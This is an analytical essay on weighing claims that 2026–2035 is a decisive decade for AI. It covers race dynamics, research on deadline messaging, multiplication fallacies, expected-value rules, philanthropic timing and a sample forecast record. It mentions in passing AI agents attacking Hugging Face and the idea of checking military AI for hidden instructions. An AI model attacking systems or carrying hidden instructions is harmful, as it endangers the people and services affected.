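The practical method is to trace each claim to its source and count the distinct sources. Many public statements about AI timelines come from METR's time horizons, a few expert surveys, a few scenarios such as *AI 2027*, and private experience inside three or four laboratories. An assessor who has already weighed the first three should count only the last as new evidence. For all this testimony combined, a Bayes factor of 1.5 to 2 seems fair for claims about timing, and a factor close to 1 for claims about persistence and choice.

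### The same alarm, opposite advice

Coxon says the people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly", so they feel they must build superintelligence first. He accepts the same stakes but asks the main American laboratories to agree on a slower pace, according to Rediff's *Former Anthropic Researcher Alleges AI Firms Are 'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026). Both sides think the next few years are critical, so the claim that this decade is decisive can't be used to choose between them.

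They disagree about their rivals and about the effects of haste. Suppose a careful laboratory would cause a disaster 10% of the time if it finished first, and its rival 20% of the time. If each is equally likely to win, the danger is 15%. Suppose racing raises the careful laboratory's chance of winning to 60%. The danger falls to

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

but only if the race makes neither of them more careless. If haste adds more than one percentage point to both risks, racing makes the danger worse. An assessor who hears "this decade is decisive, so we must hurry" should ask for evidence about this extra risk, and someone who argues for slowing down should explain why rivals would slow down too.

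Claims of inevitability can also be self-fulfilling. Fisher and Severini argue that if people believe AGI is certain to come, companies and governments have an enormous incentive to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be mainly because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Speakers who call AI unstoppable also deny that people have a choice, which is part of a decisive-decade claim.

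### What deadlines do to an audience

If deadlines move people to act, speakers who want action have a reason to set one. Most research on whether deadlines have this effect is about climate change. In 2018 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, reported that at the current rate the world would probably reach 1.5°C of warming between 2030 and 2052. Headline writers turned this into "12 years" to avoid catastrophe. They used only the early end of a range of 12 to 34 years, and they treated 1.5°C as the point where catastrophe begins, although the harm increases progressively with warming.

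Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, accept that a countdown makes an abstract problem feel urgent. They warn that it can also backfire:

- Policymakers may extend the deadline instead of meeting it, for example by blocking sunlight to hold temperatures down while emissions continue.
- Governments may use an emergency to justify authoritarian measures.
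- People may stop believing scientists if the date passes and no sudden disaster follows.
- Those who were not already worried may see the message as alarmist and reject it.

Their article is a commentary, so these are reasoned fears, not measured effects. One awkward deadline was already approaching. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising, or stayed level, after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what should happen now that the three years had passed. Emissions have since risen, and governments are still negotiating over the same goals.

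*Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?* (Dierickx, 2019) answers the commentary by arguing that climate politics already revolves around a temperature target. That is a fair defence of climate deadlines, because warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions. Dividing the emissions still allowed under the target by yearly emissions therefore gives a date. Nobody has found a similar quantity for AI, so a 2030 deadline for AI has a much weaker basis than one for carbon.

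Experiments give some support to both sides. Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to read an article with the 12-year deadline, an article that rejected the deadline, or nothing. According to UCF's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, people who read the deadline article saw climate change as a greater threat, felt more able to do something about it and gave more support to political action than people who read nothing. The researchers found no sign that the deadline made people give up. The article that rejected the deadline also made readers feel more able to act, but it didn't significantly raise their support for political action. Reading anything about climate change might raise concern, so we would need to compare the two articles directly to isolate the deadline's effect.

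*Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* (Fesenfeld, 2021) reports a larger and less encouraging experiment with 9,911 voters in Germany and the United States. People who thought climate change urgent were more likely to support policies that cost them little, but no more likely to support expensive ones. Changing how near in time the problem seemed did not increase support or dread. In another large study, which its researchers described in Scientific American, gloomy messages made people share more information about climate change but had no effect on their beliefs or their support for policy.

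The wording of a deadline also affects how people respond to it. Ozlem Tetik and David Faro compared phrases such as "water shortages by 2046" with "water shortages within 20 years". The second kind made threats feel closer and drew more engagement and support, according to King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026). But it also makes claims harder to test, because "within 20 years" has a moving end date.

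### Evidence about AI

In an experiment with 2,440 American adults, Menon and Zhang (2025, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*) told some participants that AI would cause widespread job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. The earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried than the later ones, and didn't increase support for a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the three groups given dates were more worried about unemployment than the control group, but their views on policy were the same.

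UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable. The March 2024 survey, conducted before AI agents had attacked anyone, tested a date by which something would happen to people. A deadline for people to act, such as Jared Kaplan's 2030, might work differently, but none of these experiments tested one for AI.

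Other studies test the subject matter of AI messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested themes on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction did worst in every demographic group. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious had planned to start from people's current worries about AI and lead them towards catastrophe and then regulation, but found it first needed a real case of harm, the attack on Hugging Face, to make catastrophe plausible. Engagious used focus groups, which can suggest an explanation but can't measure an effect.

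Longer arguments may change people's views more. At a public event at Harvard with a talk and a two-sided conversation, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. The median of 50% before the talk suggests the audience was far from typical of the public.

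### When a date helps

Deadlines can let people act together, an effect that none of these studies measured. Sweden could change the side of the road it drove on only because every driver knew the day. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, rich countries agreed to end nearly all production of CFCs by 1996, so a manufacturer that switched to a substitute knew its competitors would have to switch too.

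AI laboratories have the same problem. A company that slows down alone falls behind, and may not improve safety if its rivals carry on. A common date for admitting outside inspectors, or for pausing a certain kind of training, would let each company act without trusting the others to follow later.

Asayama and colleagues' objections apply much less to dates of this kind. The parties choose the date and say what each must do by then, and nobody has to believe that disaster will begin right after it. If one company misses the date, the others can see that it failed and set a new one.

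## Combining the answers and deciding how to act

An assessor who has come this far has a starting probability of about 3% for the test claim about the choices of 2026 to 2035. They also have separate judgements about its four parts. Multiplying these gives a second estimate:

P(claim) = P(timing and size) × P(persistence, given timing and size) × P(choice, given the other three)

### Three assessors

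The middle assessor keeps the figures suggested earlier. A sceptic persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor starts from a 1.5% chance that AI takes over enough work in time, adds half a percentage point for a catastrophe, and allows a 50% chance that the effect is large enough. That gives 1% for timing and size together. Someone who expects fast change, as the AI Futures Project does, might start from 56%, add four points for a catastrophe, and allow an 85% chance that the effect is large enough, which gives about 50%.

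| | Sceptic | Middle | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and size | 1% | 12% | 50% |
| Persistence, given timing and size | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Choice, given the other three | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Test claim | 0.03% | 2.3% | 21% |

All of these figures are illustrations. Nobody has measured any of them, and readers should substitute their own.

The middle assessor's result depends most on timing and size. Using the sceptic's figure for that input alone lowers the result from 2.3% to 0.2%, and using the fast-change figure raises it to 9.4%. Changing only the figure for choice moves the result between 0.5% and 4.5%, and changing only persistence moves it between 1.8% and 2.6%. But even if the middle assessor were certain that AI would transform the economy by 2035, their probability that the decade is decisive would rise only to 19%, because they doubt that policy makes enough difference.

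Testimony from insiders, with a Bayes factor of 1.5 on timing, raises the middle assessor's probability for timing from 17% to 24%, and the final result to 3.1%. The assessor finishes almost exactly where they started because, although AI progress in 2026 made the timing more plausible, slow effects on output and the chance of later correction count against the rest of the claim. They shouldn't apply another Bayes factor for AI progress to the final result, because their figure for timing already includes it.

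Comparing the two estimates also helps check the other assessors' answers. Someone who starts at 3% and ends at 0.03% is treating the evidence as about 100 times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. A sceptic who doesn't think the evidence is that strong should either defend a lower starting probability or raise one of the inputs. The fast-change assessor only has to treat the evidence as about 9 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

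### How splitting a claim can mislead

The sceptic's tiny result may come partly from the method. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts how, in August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each and multiplied these to get about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, compared with 75% in prediction markets. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the estimate of his chances at the next stage should go up.

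The assessor must estimate each part of the test claim on the assumption that the earlier parts are true. Imagine 100 possible futures. In the middle assessor's view, 12 meet the criteria for timing and size, 9 of those also meet persistence, and about 2 of those 9 also meet choice. Suppose the assessor instead estimates that 4 of all 100 futures meet the choice criterion, because in most of them AI is too minor for policy to matter much. Multiplying 12% by 75% by 4% then gives about 0.4% instead of about 2%, because it counts the futures with minor AI against the claim twice.

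People also tend to avoid very high probabilities, and the resulting errors multiply. If the true chance at each step is 80% and a cautious assessor says 70%, the combined probability after three steps is 34% instead of 51%. After ten steps it is 3% instead of 11%.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, including inventing the algorithms (60%), running the AI for under $25 an hour (16%) and avoiding derailment by war (70%), and got 0.4%. They knew that multiplying ten probabilities almost always produces a low number, so they looked for the usual errors. For example, they raised their estimate of the risk of war on the assumption that AGI was close, because a country about to lose its power might attack. They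 were right to condition the estimate this way, but small errors in the same direction could still compound. For someone who doubts the 0.4%, the 16% is the first estimate to examine.

But an argument with very few premises can hide how many things must go right, as Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) describes people who fail to multiply at all. Someone with a 90% chance of opening each of ten independent locks has only a 35% chance of opening all ten, which is lower than most people would guess.

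Lists of alternative routes to an outcome can mislead in the opposite direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of at least one, so a campaigner can make disaster look likely just by thinking of more routes. The best protection against both errors is to also estimate the whole claim directly, as with the 3% starting probability, and to explain any large gap between the two estimates.

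### Why the decade needn't be unique

A low probability doesn't settle what to do. If an action costs c and does good worth b only when the claim is true, it is worth taking when

p × b > c

At a probability of 3%, the benefit has to be more than 33 times the cost to justify acting. At 21% it has to be about 5 times the cost, and at 0.03% more than 3,000 times.

Few useful actions depend on all four parts of the claim being true, let alone on the decade being unique. Checking military AI for hidden instructions would be worthwhile even if AI did only a tenth of the world's work by 2035. The test claim would also fail if policy changed the chance of a good outcome by 40 percentage points instead of 50, but a government that could make such a difference would still have good reason to try. MacAskill doubts that ours is the most influential time, but he wrote in *Are we living at the most influential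 time in history?* that even a 0.1% chance that it is might justify spending heavily on whatever would be best in that case.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, compares AGI to the emergencies that defence planners study. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They ask whether it is plausible, whether it would matter and whether anyone is ready. But the answers don't determine how much to spend, and dividing the defence budget among many plausible emergencies still requires estimates of how likely each one is.

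### Giving now or later

Whether the present is special matters most for deciding when to spend money. MacAskill's case for waiting is that a 5% annual return multiplies resources about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Much of that increase would reflect a richer world, but if the return exceeds economic growth by one percentage point, the money's share of the world economy also becomes seven times as large over that period.

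MacAskill thinks this argument favors waiting only up to a point, although it seems to recommend waiting forever. He reasons that knowledge will eventually improve more slowly, and that each generation of delay leaves less of the future to influence. At some point, waiting longer will therefore lose more than it gains.

Trammell's model shows where that point depends on the donor's assumptions. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), he concluded that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, starts from the standard case of someone who alone controls a budget, which gives a simple rule for the share to spend each year:

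share = (r × (η − 1) + δ)/η

Here r is the investment return, η measures diminishing returns as before, and δ is the yearly rate at which the donor discounts later good. MacAskill notes that δ should include the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in. If η is 1, the share equals δ, so a donor who discounts by 1% a year should spend 1% of the fund each year. If η is 0.5 and r is 5%, the share is zero or negative whenever δ is 2.5% or less. The model then has no best plan, because waiting a little longer always looks better.

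Trammell finds that when a patient and an impatient donor support the same cause, in the simplest settings the impatient donor pays for everything early and the patient donor pays for everything later. A patient donor should therefore check who else is funding the cause now before giving a share set by a formula.

Over a decade, the same return multiplies resources by only 1.63, so a donor should spend now if a dollar does more than 1.63 times as much good now as a dollar would in ten years. If the opportunities would be equally good, let q be the chance that the window for using them closes before then. Spending now is better when

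(1 − q) × 1.63 < 1

that is, when q is above about 39%. This assumes that the 5% return is safe, that doubling the money doubles the good, that money is useless once the window closes, and that the donor learns nothing and keeps the same values while waiting.

The 39% figure is for q, the chance that one particular opportunity disappears, so it shouldn't be compared with the middle assessor's 3% for the test claim. A donor could put q at 80% for influencing a treaty due in 2027 and at 5% for training doctors.

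Diminishing returns favour dividing the money, because the first dollars do the most good in either period. If good rises with the square root of spending (η = 0.5), the best share to spend now is

1/(1 + 1.63 × (1 − q)²)

This gives 38% if the window is certain to stay open, 62% if q is 39%, and 87% if q is 70%. At the break-even point of 39%, dividing the fund this way does about 27% more good than spending everything now.

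The assumed return has become the main point of dispute. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors who expect AI to begin improving itself rapidly could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing, and should spend most of it during that period of rapid improvement. A tenfold return would raise the break-even value of q from 39% to 90%. MacAskill and Davidson consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

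Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that large donors should spend 30% to 50% of their budgets before the end of 2029, compared with the 5% in a draft by MacAskill. Its best argument is that other future donors already own AI shares. A billion dollars might be half of all giving to a cause this year. If AI shares rise tenfold, it becomes ten billion, but other donors' money grows too, and ten billion could be 1% of a trillion-dollar total. If a donor's influence depends on their share of the total, a return that everyone earns gives them no advantage. Manifund also thinks new organisations need years to earn trust and find out what works, whatever AI can do by then. MacAskill partly agrees, because he thinks the best option will often be to spend now on making later giving more effective.

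Donors who can't decide between these views can spread their giving over several years. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, supposes that money stops mattering once AI transforms the world, and that a donor would ideally give equal amounts each year until then. If that moment is equally likely to be five or ten years away, the donor gives 15% of the fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a median of seven years and a wider spread of dates, the donor gives about 20% in the first year. Dickens leaves out investment returns. When a reader suggested returns of 50% to 100% a year, based on the past performance of AI funds, he answered that other investors can see that record too and have probably already raised the prices, which is a good reason not to base a plan on a hundredfold gain.

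### Waiting for better information

A government can also gain from waiting if it will learn something that could change its decision. By MacAskill's rule, information is worth the difference it makes to the expected result, so evidence that raised the chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 80% would be worth up to a fifth of the value of a correct choice. A survey that could not change the decision is worth nothing.

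Suppose a policy costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100 if the test claim is true. If the government waits until 2030, it will know whether the claim is true, but the policy will prevent only half the loss.

| Probability of the claim | Act now (100p − 10) | Wait, then act only if true (40p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | −10.0 | 0.01 |
| 3% | −7.0 | 1.2 |
| 21% | 11.0 | 8.4 |

The sceptic would gain almost nothing from watching, the middle assessor should watch and wait, and the fast-change assessor should act at once. The better choice switches from waiting to acting at a probability of one in six.

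Nobody will know in 2030 whether the claim is true. If the signs that year wrongly pointed to "true" more than about one time in eight, a middle assessor who acted whenever they pointed to "true" would lose more than they gained. Better measurement of the work AI does is therefore worth paying for before 2030, especially for people who think the claim is almost likely enough, or only just likely enough, to act on.

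Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that compare policies. A minister learns little from a forecast that some event has a 20% chance of happening unless forecasters also estimate its chance with and without inspections. The choice criterion requires the same comparison, but published AI forecasts rarely include it.

### When a small chance deserves attention

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors already follow this principle when they investigate many healthy people with chest pain, because missing one heart attack does much more harm than a false alarm.

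Price, a philosopher, uses the space shuttle Challenger as his main example. It exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make rubber seals in the boosters fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers questioned by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests a much stricter standard for AI that might threaten everyone. He treats commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk.

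One objection is that this reasoning would let anyone stop any project by imagining a bad enough disaster, since even a tiny probability multiplied by billions of deaths is a large number. One of the NASA managers made a similar complaint when the engineers asked for a delay: "When do you want me to launch – next April?"

Price agrees that this is a reasonable worry. He answers that we should rely on experts to filter out silly alarms, and that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply works for estimates like Hubinger's 10%. It works less well for the limit of one in 10 million, because no one can estimate the risk from a new technology that precisely, so no developer could show that they had met the limit. Delaying AI could also lead to deaths if it postponed new medicines, and we should take that danger seriously even if its probability is low.

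Price's argument supports investigating a risk much more strongly than it supports prohibiting the activity that creates it. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is plenty of reason to investigate. But a particular precaution still needs evidence that it would reduce the risk. On average, a precaution that removed a thousandth of the risk would save 80,000 lives, while one that was as likely to increase the risk as to reduce it would save none.

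### Actions that pay off either way

Many sensible policies don't depend on whether the test claim is true. Others make sense only if it is, and adopting those in stages can limit the loss if the claim is false.

| | Pays off either way | Loses much of its value if the claim is false | Staged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Staff who can inspect AI systems; a duty to report incidents | A permanent income scheme sized for mass unemployment | A law that starts payments if unemployment passes a set level |
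| Funder | Training researchers; defences against pandemics | Emptying its endowment by 2030 | Spending about a fifth in the first year, then recalculating every year |
| Development agency | Bed nets; treating severely malnourished children; reliable electricity | A national data centre full of chips that soon become obsolete | Renting computing power, and building only if demand lasts |

The government should act on different problems at different times. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the timing of safety and security measures depend on what AI can do, while help for workers can wait for signs of lost jobs or changing productivity. This makes sense because a dangerous model can do harm on the day of its release, but a retraining scheme that starts two years too early will probably train people for the wrong work.

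For a development agency, the clearest losses come from diverting money. CGD's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) estimates that fortunes made from AI could generate $50 billion to $100 billion a year in giving over the next few years, and its recommendations include proven measures such as malaria nets. A net that saves a child's life in 2027 is worthwhile whether or not AI transforms the 2030s, so an agency that cut its budget for nets to pay for AI projects would be taking a risk it could easily avoid.

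Some investments are at risk if the claim is true. A programme that costs money now and brings benefits in 2050, such as training people for office jobs that AI may take over, looks good only if change is slow. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* therefore urges funders outside AI to allow for early AGI, and reports that some are already spending more this year to prepare for larger sums later. If two programmes are equally good, an agency can allow for early AGI at little expense by choosing the one that brings benefits sooner.

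### A forecast record

Sarma and colleagues complain that the study of AGI has almost no settled forecasts against which to judge forecasters. An assessor can help by writing down a forecast before the results come in. This is what the middle assessor's record might look like, with illustrative probabilities:

- Wording: choices made from 2026 to 2035 will largely determine whether AI raises or lowers human development over the following fifty years. All four criteria, with their thresholds, are attached.
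- Window: 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2035.
- Probability: 3%, recorded in December 2026.
- Main reason for doubt: policy probably won't change the chance of a good outcome by 50 points.

The record should also include indicators that can be checked before 2035. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that AI saved 1.6% of American working hours in August 2025. To reach about 25% by the end of 2035, that share would have to be about 4% at the end of 2028 and 6.5% at the end of 2030. These American figures are only a guide to the global share, which will probably be lower.

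| Last day of | Observation | Chance it happens | Claim's probability if it does | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI saves at least 4% of American working hours | 42% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| 2028 | AI completes software projects of several weeks without help | 85% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 2030 | AI saves at least 6.5% of American working hours | 32% | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 2030 | A government has reversed a major AI policy and regained the control it wanted | 69% | 2.2% | 4.9% |
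| 2035 | AI does a quarter of 2025's paid work worldwide, or has caused a catastrophe that killed 100 million people | 24% | 13% | 0% |

Each row shows the effect of one observation alone, starting from 3%. The assessor can't simply combine the rows, because a high share of work in 2028 makes a high share in 2030 more likely. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far off if AI completes projects that take several weeks. The middle assessor already expects AI to do this, so seeing it would be weak evidence for the test claim, while not seeing it would be far more informative.

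Even if AI meets the timing criterion, the claim's probability rises to only 13%, because the effect's size, persistence and dependence on choice would still be in doubt. The claim can't be finally confirmed until 2086, but it could be proved false at the end of 2035.

The assessor may change the probability at any time, as long as they record the date and the reason and keep the old figure, but they may not change the wording, the thresholds or the window. If the timing criterion hasn't been met by 31 December 2035, they must mark the claim wrong, even if AI seems certain to meet the criterion in 2036. Anyone who then believes the next decade will be decisive must open a new record and count the old claim among the failures when setting the new claim's starting probability.
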